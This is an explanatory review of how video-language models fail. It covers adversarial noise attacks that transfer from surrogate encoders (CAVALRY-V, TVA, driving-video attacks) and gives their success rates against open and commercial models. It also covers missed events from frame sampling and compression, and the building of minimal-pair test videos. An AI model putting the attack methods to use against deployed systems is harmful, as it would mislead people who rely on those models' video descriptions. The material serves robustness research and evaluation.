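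The paper's average for a second set of questions, MSRVTT-QA, is 58.26% in the abstract but 60.76% in the results table. The four rates in the table average 60.76%, so the abstract's number is probably outdated or a mistake.

It is less clear how far these results apply to an unfamiliar model. The attack worked best on VideoChat and Video-LLaMA, which use BLIP-2's image encoder and projector, so the attacker had access to an important part of both targets. The rates of 45% to 48% on the other two models better indicate how well the attack works when the surrogate and the target are less closely related.

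As further evidence that BLIP-2 resembles its targets, Huang and colleagues tracked how far the altered features moved from the clean ones during the attack, and found correlations above 0.90 between BLIP-2 and each of the four targets. This is weak evidence, because any two curves that fall steadily over the same 50 steps will correlate strongly.

The average success rate rose with the perturbation budget, from 18.2% at 2/255 to 25.6% at 4/255, 40.7% at 8/255 and 69.8% at 32/255. With full access to Qwen3-VL, attackers replaced the main subject in 63.3% of video pairs at only 2/255, under a much stricter standard for success. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that attackers without access need much more visible noise.

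The same altered videos also made the models' descriptions worse, although the optimisation had used other questions. VideoChat's average caption score fell from 54.2 to 7.0 out of 100, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video's fell from 62.0 to 38.0. GPT-4o-mini gave these scores by comparing each description with a reference caption.

### CAVALRY-V: generating the noise in one pass

I2V-MLLM runs a new optimisation for every video. For CAVALRY-V, Zhang, Hu and colleagues instead trained a network to generate a perturbation for each input frame, as in the earlier GCMA. Training the generator took a lot of computation, but it can now process up to 300 frames at once and perturb a video of several minutes within seconds.

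The generator learned by attacking a surrogate, the smallest InternVL-2.5 model, which has 1 billion parameters. Its training rewarded perturbations that made the correct answer less probable and moved the surrogate's visual features away from their values on the clean video. It also rewarded changes to the features of a separate image classifier trained to resist adversarial noise. Such classifiers react more smoothly to small changes, which the researchers expected to help the attack transfer to other models.

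Most of the training used still images. The generator first trained for 1.4 million steps on pictures from LAION-400M, a huge collection of captioned images, always with the same request to describe the picture. It then trained on more varied questions about images, and finally on video frames. Each batch in this last stage came from a single video, to teach the generator to produce noise that stays consistent from frame to frame. A generator trained in all three stages did more damage to every target than one trained only in the first.

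The researchers tested seven models on MMBench-Video, a set of questions about videos that last 30 seconds to 6 minutes. An LLM judge scores each answer from 0 to 3. The perturbation budget was 16/255.

| Target | Clean score | After CAVALRY-V | After the best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.88 | 1.70 | 1.71 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.63 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 1.61 | 1.42 | 1.47 |
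| Aria | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.59 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.45 | 1.25 | 1.30 |

Every model's score fell, but by only 6% to 14% of its clean value. The abstract reports a 22.8% average improvement over the best earlier attacks, which sounds larger because it is relative to the drops those attacks caused. For GPT-4.1 Mini, a drop of 0.18 instead of 0.17 counts as a 5.9% improvement.

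The results for the two commercial models are also noisier than those for the others. Their scores in some categories differ by large, regular steps, which suggests that the researchers tested them on far fewer questions. For example, every hallucination score is a multiple of 0.25, as it would be with only four questions. Gemini's score for logical reasoning rose under attack, from 1.30 to 1.70. The overall drops of 0.18 and 0.20 probably reflect a real effect, but differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods mean little.

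InternVL2.5-8B, which belongs to the same family as the surrogate, lost about 12% of its score, slightly less than the roughly 14% lost by the unrelated Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A target from the surrogate's family is therefore not always easier to attack.

The drops may be small partly because some questions depend little on the video. Zhang, Hu and colleagues show one altered video with four questions. The model mistook a Mercedes-Benz for a Fiat and gave wrong answers to two other questions, although it had recognised what was in the picture. It still described non-Newtonian fluids correctly. The perturbation damages only the information from the frames, so when a question names the topic, the model can rely on what it learned in training. For example, a model could explain why a dropped ball bounces without seeing the ball, but it would need the video to tell which of two balls fell first. Four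 answers about one video do not establish how often this happens, but the idea fits the earlier finding that Video-ChatGPT answered many questions correctly when it received only black frames.

### TVA: attacking through an open encoder

Lu and colleagues studied an attacker who knows which open encoder a model uses but cannot query the model or access its other weights, its training data or the questions it will be asked. Their method, TVA, computes the perturbation on the encoder alone, usually with a budget of 8/255. It increases the difference between each frame's altered and clean features, and uses a contrastive loss that compares each frame's features with those of other frames and with its own clean version. Another term makes the features of neighbouring frames less alike, so that the encoded video is no longer continuous.

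One target was Video-LLaVA, which uses an open encoder called LanguageBind. On a benchmark of 20 kinds of multiple-choice question about videos, TVA changed an average of 42.1% of the model's correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 29.5% for the best standard method. TVA's rate was 79.0% for telling similar actions apart, 68.0% for questions about how people interact with objects, and 20.0% for questions about changes of state.

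TVA averaged 61.4% against LLaVA-NeXT on three tasks from another benchmark, using the SigLIP encoder as the surrogate. A standard method using the same encoder averaged 59.1%, while two general-purpose attacks reached 32% to 34%. Most of the attack's strength here seems to have come from the choice of encoder, with little from TVA's additional losses.

Lu and colleagues also used SigLIP to attack two commercial models, with the budget raised to 16/255. On action-recognition questions, they report success rates of 48.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3% on GPT-5 Mini, compared with 76.1% on LLaVA-NeXT at half the budget. One would expect this gap if the commercial models do not use SigLIP, but the companies have not disclosed their encoders. The researchers used 100 videos for each task on this benchmark, so both commercial rates could easily be off by ten percentage points.

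### Driving videos and the word-overlap measure

The highest rates come from a study of driving videos, but its measure of success makes them hard to interpret. Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, attacked three models that describe video from a car's camera. Video-LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL are general models, while Dolphins is fine-tuned for driving.

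The attack has two stages. In the first, an object detector finds cars, pedestrians and other objects in 60 selected frames, and the attacker perturbs only those areas, by up to 32/255. In the second, the attacker uses LanguageBind as the surrogate and adds noise of up to 16/255 where the detected objects move between frames, to make neighbouring frames seem less connected.

| Target | First stage only, BDD100K | Both stages, BDD100K | Both stages, nuScenes |
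|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 32.6% | 71.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 45.0% | 84.2% | 96.5% |
| Dolphins | 46.9% | 46.2% | 47.1% |

The researchers used 800 driving videos from the BDD100K collection and 85 from the nuScenes collection. They counted an attack as successful if the descriptions of the original and altered videos had a word overlap below 0.5. Word overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both descriptions, divided by the number that appear in either.

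Two descriptions can fall below this threshold and still mean the same thing. "A car stops at a red light" and "The vehicle halts at a red light" share four of their nine distinct words, an overlap of 0.44, so the attack would count as a success even though the model made no mistake. Conversely, "The car turns left at the junction" and "The car turns right at the junction" have an overlap of 0.71, so an attack that caused this serious error would count as a failure.

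Bin Jahlan and colleagues asked each model about the original video once and about the altered video once, so their results do not show how much the wording would vary without an attack. However, some descriptions of the altered videos contain real errors. For example, Dolphins described the car in the original video as moving forward and then stopping, but in the altered video it described the car only as driving forward.

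The differences between the models may also reflect how much each one varies its wording. Qwen2.5-VL had a higher rate than Video-LLaVA, even though Video-LLaVA uses the surrogate's encoder and so should be the easiest target. Qwen2.5-VL may vary its wording more. Bin Jahlan and colleagues suggest that Dolphins resisted because fine-tuning for driving made it more robust, but a model that describes most driving scenes in similar phrases would also score well on word overlap. Comparing the facts in the descriptions, such as whether the car stopped, would help decide between these explanations.

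### What is known about commercial models

The commercial models in these video tests all date from 2025 or earlier. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) adds two older ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had 74% and 70% accuracy on clean videos, and reports that the accuracy of both dropped significantly on perturbed videos. Among open models, LLaVA-Video-7B fell from 66% to 49%, while VideoLLaMA3-7B stayed at 66%. Models with secret weights evidently do not always resist perturbed videos better than open models do.

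No public study appears to have tested perturbed videos on commercial models released in 2026. The nearest evidence comes from still images, where attacks developed on other models have made recent models produce outputs the attacker chose. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports targeted success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), one altered picture of a pizza led versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to describe elephants.

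Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), an attack that altered both a picture and its caption succeeded on 72.4% of pairs with GPT-4.1 Mini and 49.5% with the newer GPT-5 Mini, but the Claude results show the opposite trend. The model in that test only had to judge whether the picture and caption matched, which is easier to disrupt than a full description. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) notes that direct transfer to commercial models is weaker because they differ more from the available surrogates, so its tests on commercial models combined several surrogates with random changes to the input.

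These results make it unlikely that the 2026 models are immune to perturbed videos, since a video is a series of images. But a video perturbation must still work after the service's frame sampling and any averaging across frames. None of the video attacks described here made a commercial model report a false scene that the attacker chose.

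## What can a model miss because of how it samples and compresses frames?

A video-language model can miss an event because no sampled frame shows it. It can also miss a detail that a sampled frame does show, because token compression blends the detail into its surroundings. An ordinary clip can cause either error without any change to its pixels.

### Events that fall between frames

Suppose a model samples 16 frames from a 64-second video, so that the frames are four seconds apart. At a random moment a ball falls, and the fall lasts one second. A frame catches the fall only if it starts within the second before that frame, which is one second out of every four. The probability is therefore one quarter. For an event of length d in a video of length L, with k evenly spaced frames:

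probability of catching the event = d × k ÷ L, up to a maximum of 1

In *Caved or Convinced*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) call d × k ÷ L the coverage ratio, where d is the event's duration, k is the number of sampled frames and L is the video's length. A sampler can miss the event only if this ratio is below 1, which means the event is shorter than the gap between frames. Many samplers always include the first and last frames. With these samplers, 16 frames leave 15 gaps of about 4.3 seconds, and the probability of sampling the event drops to 23%.

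Questions about several events are harder. If two one-second events happen at unrelated times, the model receives both with probability 1/16. It receives both or neither if they start exactly four seconds apart, and never receives both if they start two seconds apart. If the model has to count five such events at unrelated times, the chance that it receives all five is about one in a thousand.

Cao and colleagues tested this by inserting two short action clips into a longer background video and asking nine open models which action came first. They also made a version with the two actions swapped. They always sampled 16 frames and varied only the moments at which they took them. This didn't change the video, so no viewer could have noticed it. When the frames missed both actions, the model received identical frames from both versions, so no model could do better than 50%. When the frames caught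 both, five models were right 73% to 83% of the time, while the other four stayed close to 50%.

Google's Gemini models sample one frame per second by default, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), a log of changes to developer documentation. Qwen3-VL samples two frames per second by default. A half-second event therefore has a 50% chance of appearing in Gemini's frames and is certain to appear in Qwen3-VL's, unless the video is long enough to exceed Qwen3-VL's limit of 768 frames. In a one-hour video, that limit leaves 4.7 seconds between frames, and Qwen3-VL's chance of capturing the event falls to about 11%.

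### Motion that appears to run backwards

Sampling can also make motion look different from what it was. Imagine a wheel with one painted mark, turning forward 1.5 times a second. At two frames per second, the wheel makes three quarters of a turn between frames. This leaves the mark exactly where a quarter turn backward would have left it. The backward turn is the shorter movement, so the wheel appears to turn backward 0.5 times a second. This is temporal aliasing, and it also explains why wheels in films sometimes seem to spin the wrong way. In general:

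apparent speed = true speed − n × sampling rate

where n is the whole number that brings the result closest to zero. Here, 1.5 − 1 × 2 = −0.5.

The sampler has to take more than two frames per turn to avoid the illusion. At four frames per second, the mark moves three eighths of a turn between frames, so the forward rotation is shorter than the backward one. A wheel with identical spokes needs a higher rate because it looks the same after only part of a turn. Aliasing can also hide a change completely. A lamp that flashes once a second will look permanently lit or permanently dark at one frame per second, depending on when sampling starts.

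*The Low-Frequency Trap* (Baskar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring aliasing. It tested whether models could count regular events in simple 24-second animations. The events occurred between 0.5 and 4 times a second, and Gemini 3.6 Flash received one frame per second. It gave the exact count in 37.1% of videos where something changed state and stayed that way, 19.6% where a ball hit a wall, and 6.4% where something blinked. Some of these errors may involve aliasing, but the experiment does not separate aliasing from missing events that fell between frames.

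Gemini's results on counting state changes fit the sampling arithmetic well. At up to one change per second, it reliably counted as many as 12 changes (correctly in at least eight of ten videos). At 1.5 changes per second, it was reliable only up to two changes. At one change per second, each state lasts exactly as long as the gap between Gemini's sampled frames, so at higher rates the sampler must skip some states. But sampling can't explain every failure, because Qwen3-VL received two frames per second and still could not count reliably at 0.5 changes per second.

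### What denser sampling recovers

Standard video benchmarks are a poor measure of how much information sampling loses, because many of their questions don't depend on brief events. Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* that GPT-4o answered up to half the questions in two popular benchmarks correctly without any video. Several models also scored about as well when the frames were shuffled.

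Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Moment-Video*, therefore collected 1,000 questions that depend on brief events, such as an object falling or a ball changing direction. In a sample of 300 questions, they timed the necessary events and found a median length of 0.54 seconds. People answered 84.3% of the questions they were given correctly. The models did much worse, and a higher sampling rate helped some of them more than others:

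| Model | 1 frame per second | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.3% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 36.2% | 37.0% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 24.1% | 24.8% | 25.3% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.6% | 27.1% |

Two reviewers inspected the sampled frames for the 300 questions to check whether the models had received the evidence they needed. At one frame per second, Qwen3.5-27B had received enough evidence to answer 69 of the questions. At eight frames per second, it had enough to answer 291, but its accuracy on all 300 rose only from 26.0% to 27.3%.

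The model had little accuracy to lose from missing frames because it seldom made good use of the evidence when it had it. At eight frames per second, it answered only 27.8% of questions correctly when the frames contained sufficient evidence. At one frame per second, it answered 23.9% correctly when the frames contained none of the necessary evidence, presumably by guessing from the rest of the scene. The reviewers who judged whether the evidence was sufficient knew the correct answers, which may have made them too generous, but this could hardly account for errors on more than 70% of the questions.

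Other models do benefit from a higher frame rate. On 299 short videos, GPT-5.4 improved from 17.1% at one frame per second to 31.8% at eight. Seed-2.0-Pro, the best model in the main comparison, scored 39.6% with its provider's default processing but 24.0% when Liu and colleagues gave it one frame per second and at most 64 frames. The logs did not include the number of frames the default uses, so a user could not tell which events it might skip.

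Baskar and colleagues got similarly mixed results. Raising Gemini's sampling rate from one to four frames per second increased its accuracy on the bouncing ball from 19.6% to 29.3%. When they instead supplied three frames around each wall contact, accuracy reached 68.6%. It was nearly perfect for up to five contacts and close to zero for ten or more. The 68.6% may overstate the model's ability to count contacts, because it could have counted the groups of frames instead.

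A model can also miss an event when the input contains many other frames. Cao and colleagues kept the gap between frames constant and made the video longer, so that the same two actions took up a smaller share of the input. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from about 76% with 16 frames to 53% with 24, although the frames still showed both actions. The accuracy of LLaVA-Video and Molmo2 fell much less, even with 64 frames. In *Moment-Video*, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 40.8% of questions correctly for videos of five to ten seconds and 4.8% for videos longer than three minutes. The second figure is one correct answer out of 21, so it shows little more than the direction of the trend.

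People also fail when the sampling rate is low enough. *Time Blindness* (2025) used videos whose content is visible only through motion. Three participants identified about 95% of them at 20 frames per second, 59.4% at 10 and none at 1. Four models scored zero at every rate. We can't infer anything about the models' perception from their score at 1 frame per second, since the participants also scored zero. But their failure at 20 must come from how they process the frames, because people could identify most of the videos at that rate.

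### How samplers choose frames

The examples so far assume evenly spaced frames, but a sampler can choose frames in other ways. *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uniform, similarity-based and question-guided sampling. Suppose the earlier clip of a ball under one of three identical cups lasts a minute, swapping two cups takes one second, and nothing else moves.

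Uniform sampling takes frames at fixed intervals whatever they show. It may skip the swap and spend nearly all its frames on motionless cups.

Similarity-based sampling starts with more frames and removes those that look alike. This preserves variety, but if two identical cups are swapped, the frames before and after look the same and may be removed as duplicates. Repeated events, such as the second and third bounces of a ball, may be lost in the same way. Because the method doesn't use the question to choose frames, it can also keep a distinctive frame that is irrelevant to the answer.

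Question-guided sampling scores frames by their relevance to the question and keeps the highest-scoring ones. For "Where is the ball?", it may favour the opening frames, where the ball is visible, over the swap, when the ball is hidden. Zhu and colleagues warn that such samplers can discard context that is only weakly related to the question. Cao and colleagues point out that if the question contains a false claim, the sampler may select frames that seem to support it.

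Liu and colleagues compared uniform sampling with two question-guided methods, AKS and A.I.R., using 64 frames per video. Uniform sampling captured 582 of 609 brief events, AKS captured 567, and A.I.R. captured at most 562. Accuracy for each of three models varied by no more than one percentage point across the methods. However, half the videos lasted about eight seconds or less, and 64 evenly spaced frames are close together in such a short clip. Question-guided sampling can help more in long videos, where uniform frames are far apart.

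Gemini now has an optional "agentic" mode in which the model moves through the timeline and loads only the frames, sound and transcript it needs. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%* notes that the published comparison was against ordinary processing at one frame per second and low resolution. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the new mode catches brief events better than dense uniform sampling would.

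A fixed schedule can also give a single frame far too much weight. In *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) tested a Google service that assigned labels to videos. They inserted a still image every two seconds, or one frame in 50 at a typical frame rate, using pictures of a car, a building, a plate of food and a laptop in each of three sample videos. In all 12 combinations, the service's most confident label described the inserted picture. It labeled a video of zoo animals "Audi" with 98% confidence when the picture was of a car. Inserting the image once per second was enough to determine the labels for every individual shot too.

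The researchers did not know how the service worked. Their results would make sense if it examined only a few frames at regular intervals and treated each as representative of the frames around it. The service was not a video-language model, and its behaviour in 2017 is weak evidence of what Gemini would do today.

### Details lost in token compression

The model has to represent each sampled frame with a limited number of visual tokens. Google Cloud's *Video understanding* gives 70 tokens per frame as one model's default. According to the software company Fora Soft, Gemini's high-resolution setting uses 258, and Google recommends it for fine text and small details.

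A small object may fill only a small part of the area one token covers. If 70 tokens divided a 1280 × 720 frame equally, each would cover about 115 × 115 pixels, and a ball 20 pixels wide would fill 2.4% of that area. With 258 tokens, each would cover about 60 × 60 pixels, and the ball would fill 8.8%. The model may not divide frames this evenly.

A trained merger, like the one in Qwen3-VL, can learn to preserve a small object along with its background. Plain averaging is more likely to lose it. If a model averages 16 vectors and only one represents the object, that vector contributes one sixteenth of the result.

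Video-ChatGPT, one of the early models that FMM-Attack targeted, averages its visual features separately over time and space, as Feng and colleagues describe. Averaging over time produces one vector for each position in the picture. Reversing the order of the frames doesn't change an average, so these vectors are the same whether a ball rolls left or right along the same path. Averaging over space produces one vector for each frame, which preserves the order but makes the ball's position less precise. The model therefore has to work out the ball's direction without a precise record of where it was in each frame.

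A video-language model can fail to report clearly visible content because of how it samples frames or how it compresses them. Zhu and colleagues traced some of these failures to compression by turning that step off.

Developers have to balance the loss from skipping frames against the loss from compressing them. The 2,240 tokens that Qwen3-VL uses for ten frames of the five-second clip would cover 32 frames at 70 tokens each. The extra frames would capture shorter events, but each frame would be represented in less detail.

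The effect of object size on accuracy is less well measured than that of frame rate. In *Moment-Video*, the models averaged 45.5% on videos of lightning but only 16.3% on manual assembly and 13.5% on industrial machinery. Liu and colleagues suggest that small objects may partly explain these differences, but the categories also differ in movement, clutter and the type of question. A cleaner test would render the same event with the object at several sizes, and give the model frames from the same moments and the same number of tokens per frame.

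## How is a test video constructed so that people read it correctly and a model does not?

Researchers usually begin with a weakness they suspect in a model, such as losing track of a hidden object. They make two nearly identical videos for which the same question has different right answers. People who notice the difference answer correctly both times, but a model that misses it tends to give the same answer twice and so gets at least one wrong.

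### From a suspected weakness to a pair of videos

The procedure has six steps:

1. State the weakness narrowly enough that a video could disprove it. "The model is bad at motion" is too vague. "The model cannot tell whether someone is shaking a cup or holding it still" is testable.
2. Write one question with one right answer, such as "Is the person shaking the cup?"
3. Make a minimal pair, which is two videos that differ only in the fact asked about, so that the right answer changes.
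4. Show the videos to people who do not know the intended answers, and discard the pair if they disagree.
5. Give the model each video in a separate conversation, with the same question and settings.
6. If the model fails, change one factor at a time to find the cause.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 600 such pairs about events in time for *TimeBlind*. GPT-5 drafted paired descriptions, for example of a girl walking through a park who gradually speeds up in one and slows down in the other. Ten people filmed more than half of the pairs and were told to keep the people, props, scene and camera angle the same. The two videos also had to be about equally long, because otherwise a model might recognise the slower walk by the number of frames.

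Two reviewers checked each pair independently, and the researchers kept it only if both approved every combination of video and question. Four other people then took the test. The researchers divided each pair's videos and questions among them, so nobody could work out an answer by comparing the two videos. Together, the four answered 98.8% of the questions correctly for both videos.

### Pair accuracy

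Pair accuracy is the share of minimal pairs in which the model answers correctly for both videos. Suppose a test has 100 pairs, each with a yes/no question. A model that always answers "yes" is right for 100 of the 200 videos, or 50%, but its pair accuracy is 0%. A model that guesses independently for each video also gets about 50% of the videos right, and its pair accuracy is about 25%, because it has to guess correctly twice per pair.

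With two possible answers, the two scores also show how often the model failed to react to the difference between the videos. Whenever it gives the same answer to both, exactly one answer is right. Therefore:

share of pairs with the same answer twice = 2 × (single-video accuracy − pair accuracy)

The last column of this table applies the formula to the scores in *TimeBlind*:

| Who answered | Single-video accuracy | Pair accuracy | Same answer twice |
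|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 57.8% | 18.1% | 79% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.9% | 38.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 58.5% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 60.2% | 32% |
| People | 99.3% | 98.8% | 1% |

LLaVA-Video-7B seems slightly better than guessing on single videos, but its pair accuracy is below the 25% expected from guessing. It gave the same answer to both videos in about four out of five pairs.

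The researchers also gave GPT-5 the questions without any video, so its input was the same for both halves of a pair. Its pair accuracy was 9.4%. A model that always gave the same answer to the same input would have scored zero, so GPT-5's answers must have varied between runs. A model can therefore pass or fail a single pair by luck.

### A ball and two cups

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model's answers depend on where a ball is hidden but not on what happens to the cup afterwards. To test this, the researcher asks the model, "Is the ball under the left cup at the end?"

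The researcher puts two identical, opaque cups on a table and fixes the camera in place. In one video a hand puts the ball under the left cup, and in the other under the right. In both, the hand then swaps the cups once, in full view. The researcher also films a second pair in which the cups stay where they are, to check that the model can see where the ball went in. Each way of answering leaves a different pattern:

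| Way of answering | Left, no swap | Right, no swap | Left, then swap | Right, then swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the ball | yes | no | no | yes |
| Always says "yes" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Reports where the ball went in | yes | no | yes | no |

A model that reports only where the ball went in gets both videos without a swap right and both videos with a swap wrong. Scoring below chance on the videos with a swap therefore points to this specific mistake.

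The sampled frames must also contain enough evidence. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) gives a condition for identical objects. Between consecutive frames, each object must move less than half the smallest distance between any two objects. Otherwise, nobody can be sure from the frames which object went where. Suppose two cups start 30 cm apart, stay at least 10 cm apart as they pass, and take two seconds to swap. Each cup must then move less than 5 cm between frames. Sampling at four frames per second meets this limit, because each cup moves about 4 cm between frames. At one frame per second, each cup moves at least 15 cm, which is too far.

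Next, the researcher films 20 versions of each pair with different cups, tables and hands, and checks that viewers answer them correctly. Suppose the model passes 19 of the 20 pairs without a swap but none of the 20 pairs with a swap, and its answers match where the ball went in. A model that guessed would pass about five pairs in each set of 20. The researcher can conclude that the model detected where the ball went in but did not take the swap into account.

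To find out why the model fails, the researcher could put a red sticker on one cup and change nothing else. If the model now passes, it can find a cup again by its appearance but has trouble following identical cups as they move. If it still fails, the researcher could sample frames more often or slow down the swap.

Liu and Lee ran a larger version of this test with rendered videos. When the cups did not move, most models were almost always right. Accuracy dropped sharply after one swap and soon fell to chance. Using only two cups did not improve accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash often failed even without a swap, because their answers described swaps that never happened. Both models were nearly always right when asked where the ball was at the start instead of at the end, so they had detected the ball going in.

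Newer models can do better if they reason before answering. In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark with three cups and five swaps, at eight frames per second. GPT-6 Sol was right 30% of the time when it answered directly, about the same as guessing, and 84% of the time when it reasoned first. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 96% with reasoning. With sixteen swaps, GPT-6 Sol scored 78%, but Claude Opus 5.5 fell to 34%. A result on this benchmark therefore applies only to the model, way of answering and number of swaps tested.

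### Filming, editing, rendering and generating

The cup videos could come from a camera, an editing program, 3D software or a video generator. Each method has its own advantages and faults:

| Method | Control | Realism | Main cost | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filming | Moderate, since two takes never match exactly | High | People's time | Differences in props, hands or timing |
| Editing | High, but only for changes an edit can make | High, unless the edit looks unnatural | Low | Backward writing, impossible motion |
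| 3D rendering | Almost complete | Usually lower | Building the first scene | Artificial look |
| Generation | Limited | Varies | Computing and checking | Missing actions, artifacts, ambiguous labels |

Filmed videos can contain unintended clues. The Perception Test, an older benchmark, includes 189 filmed cup games. Liu and Lee found that some cups were transparent and others looked different from each other, so a model could find the ball without following it. Gemini 3 Pro answered 80% of the questions about the 189 videos correctly, but only 31%, no better than guessing, on the 65 videos with three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap.

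An edit is useful only if it changes the right answer. Playing a video backwards turns opening a door into closing it, but does not change the door's colour. In *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify each question by whether its answer would change if the video were mirrored or reversed. They also added "None of the above" to multiple-choice questions, because the right answer after an edit may not be among the original options. *No Place to Hide* (2026) prefers reversing a video to shuffling it, because reversal keeps more of the events intact. But reversal can produce impossible scenes, such as a ball that jumps from the floor into a hand.

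With 3D software, a researcher can change how many times the cups are swapped without changing the cups, lighting or camera. But a model may then fail because the scene looks artificial. In *TimeBlind*, GPT-5 answered all four combinations of video and question correctly for 39.1% of simulated pairs and 47.4% of filmed ones. Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on both, at 47.3% and 48.6%. There were only about 110 simulated pairs, and they may have tested different abilities from the filmed ones, so GPT-5's lower score is weak evidence that rendering itself causes errors.

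Both videos in a pair should be made by the same method. If every "yes" video were filmed and every "no" video generated, a model could answer from the look of the picture.

### CounterVid: generating the action that did not happen

A video generator can produce many realistic scenes without actors or a camera. Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *CounterVid*, used one to make short clips that share a scene but show different actions, which they call counterfactual videos. They intended most of the clips for training, and kept some for testing. Their method works as follows:

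1. Software picks the frame of a real video that best matches the video's caption.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet proposes other actions that could plausibly follow from that frame, and removes any that are unrealistic or too similar to each other.
3. An image editor alters the frame to show the result of each action, such as popcorn spilled from a bowl. Claude checks that the result is right and the scene unchanged, and otherwise rewrites the instruction, for up to five attempts.
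4. A video generator, Wan2.2, receives the original frame, the edited frame and a description of the action, and produces a clip of about three seconds.

The researchers discard the real video, so both clips in a pair are synthetic. For questions about order, they join several clips of the same scene in different sequences.

Making about 26,000 training pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected video or answer, took about 3,000 hours of GPU time, or roughly seven minutes per pair, and $60 in language-model fees. By comparison, reviewing each pair for *TimeBlind* took about six minutes of human time, on top of the filming.

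Ten people checked each of 300 test examples. They judged 87.8% of the labels correct, 6.8% ambiguous and 5.4% wrong, and rated the visual quality of 12.0% of the examples as poor or very poor. Poppi and colleagues then sorted the faults in 46 flagged examples, some of which had more than one:

- In 39, the action did not happen properly. In one clip, a sheet of graph paper was supposed to slide but stayed where it was.
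- In 18, there were visible artifacts, such as an animal whose identity and anatomy drifted as it moved.
- In 11, the label was ambiguous. One example involved dropping banknotes, fanning them out and pulling back a hand, but the actions and their order were unclear.
- In none did the scene itself turn into a different one.

A missing action is a serious fault in a test video because a model that correctly says the paper stayed still would be marked wrong. It may also be the most common fault, since Claude checks the edited frame but the only automatic check on the finished clip is a safety filter.

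The human check was also weaker than the one for *TimeBlind*. Evaluators saw the intended answer beside the video, which may have made them more likely to accept it. When an example contrasted two videos, they judged the answer only against the preferred one, so they did not confirm that the answer was wrong for the other. Before such clips are used as a test, viewers should answer for both videos without seeing the intended answers.

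Poppi and colleagues trained three models on the clips with direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred response more probable relative to a rejected one. In 30% of the examples, the model learned to favour the right answer over a wrong one for the same video. In the other 70%, it learned to give an answer a higher probability for the video it fitted than for the counterfactual one. The table shows average accuracy on the CounterVid test:

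| Model | Before training | Contrasting answers only | Contrasting answers and videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36.9% | 43.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.8% | 63.9% | 66.2% |
| InternVL3-9B | 53.8% | 72.0% | 74.0% |

Contrasting answers produced most of the improvement, and contrasting videos added about two percentage points. An earlier method that used cropped and shuffled videos as the rejected examples barely helped two of the models and lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy to 47.5%. This suggests the rejected video should show a different action rather than a damaged version of the same one.

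Some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format. InternVL3-9B's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 61.3% when it had to put numbered actions in order, but only from 66.3% to 74.1% when it described the order in its own words.

The training also helped on videos from other sources. InternVL3-9B improved from 39.3% to 88.8% on the questions about order in VidHalluc. That benchmark is made from real footage, so the model had not merely learned to exploit flaws in the generated clips. General video understanding changed little, although InternVL3-9B's accuracy at matching captions to videos fell from 76.7% to 69.5%.

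### Searching for videos that an encoder confuses

Researchers can also search existing footage for pairs that a model is likely to confuse. Li, Im and Fazli (2024), in *VidHalluc*, did this by comparing how different image encoders represent the same two videos. For each encoder, they averaged the features of a video into one vector and calculated the similarity between the two videos' vectors. They selected a pair as a candidate if:

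- its similarity was above 0.9 according to CLIP or SigLIP; and
- its similarity was below 0.6 according to DINOv2.

CLIP and SigLIP learned by matching pictures with captions, so they tend to give similar vectors to scenes with similar descriptions. DINOv2 learned from pictures alone and responds more to how things look. A pair of videos with a CLIP similarity of 0.94 and a DINOv2 similarity of 0.52 would pass. A pair with 0.94 and 0.85 would fail because the videos look too alike, and a pair with 0.70 and 0.52 would fail because CLIP already separates them. If a pair passes, a video-language model built on CLIP or SigLIP may get too little information to tell the two actions apart.

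The two videos in a VidHalluc pair generally differ in more than one visible detail, so readers cannot tell from a wrong answer which detail the model missed. A minimal pair, such as two cup videos that differ in only one detail, would probably fail the DINOv2 condition because the frames would look too similar.

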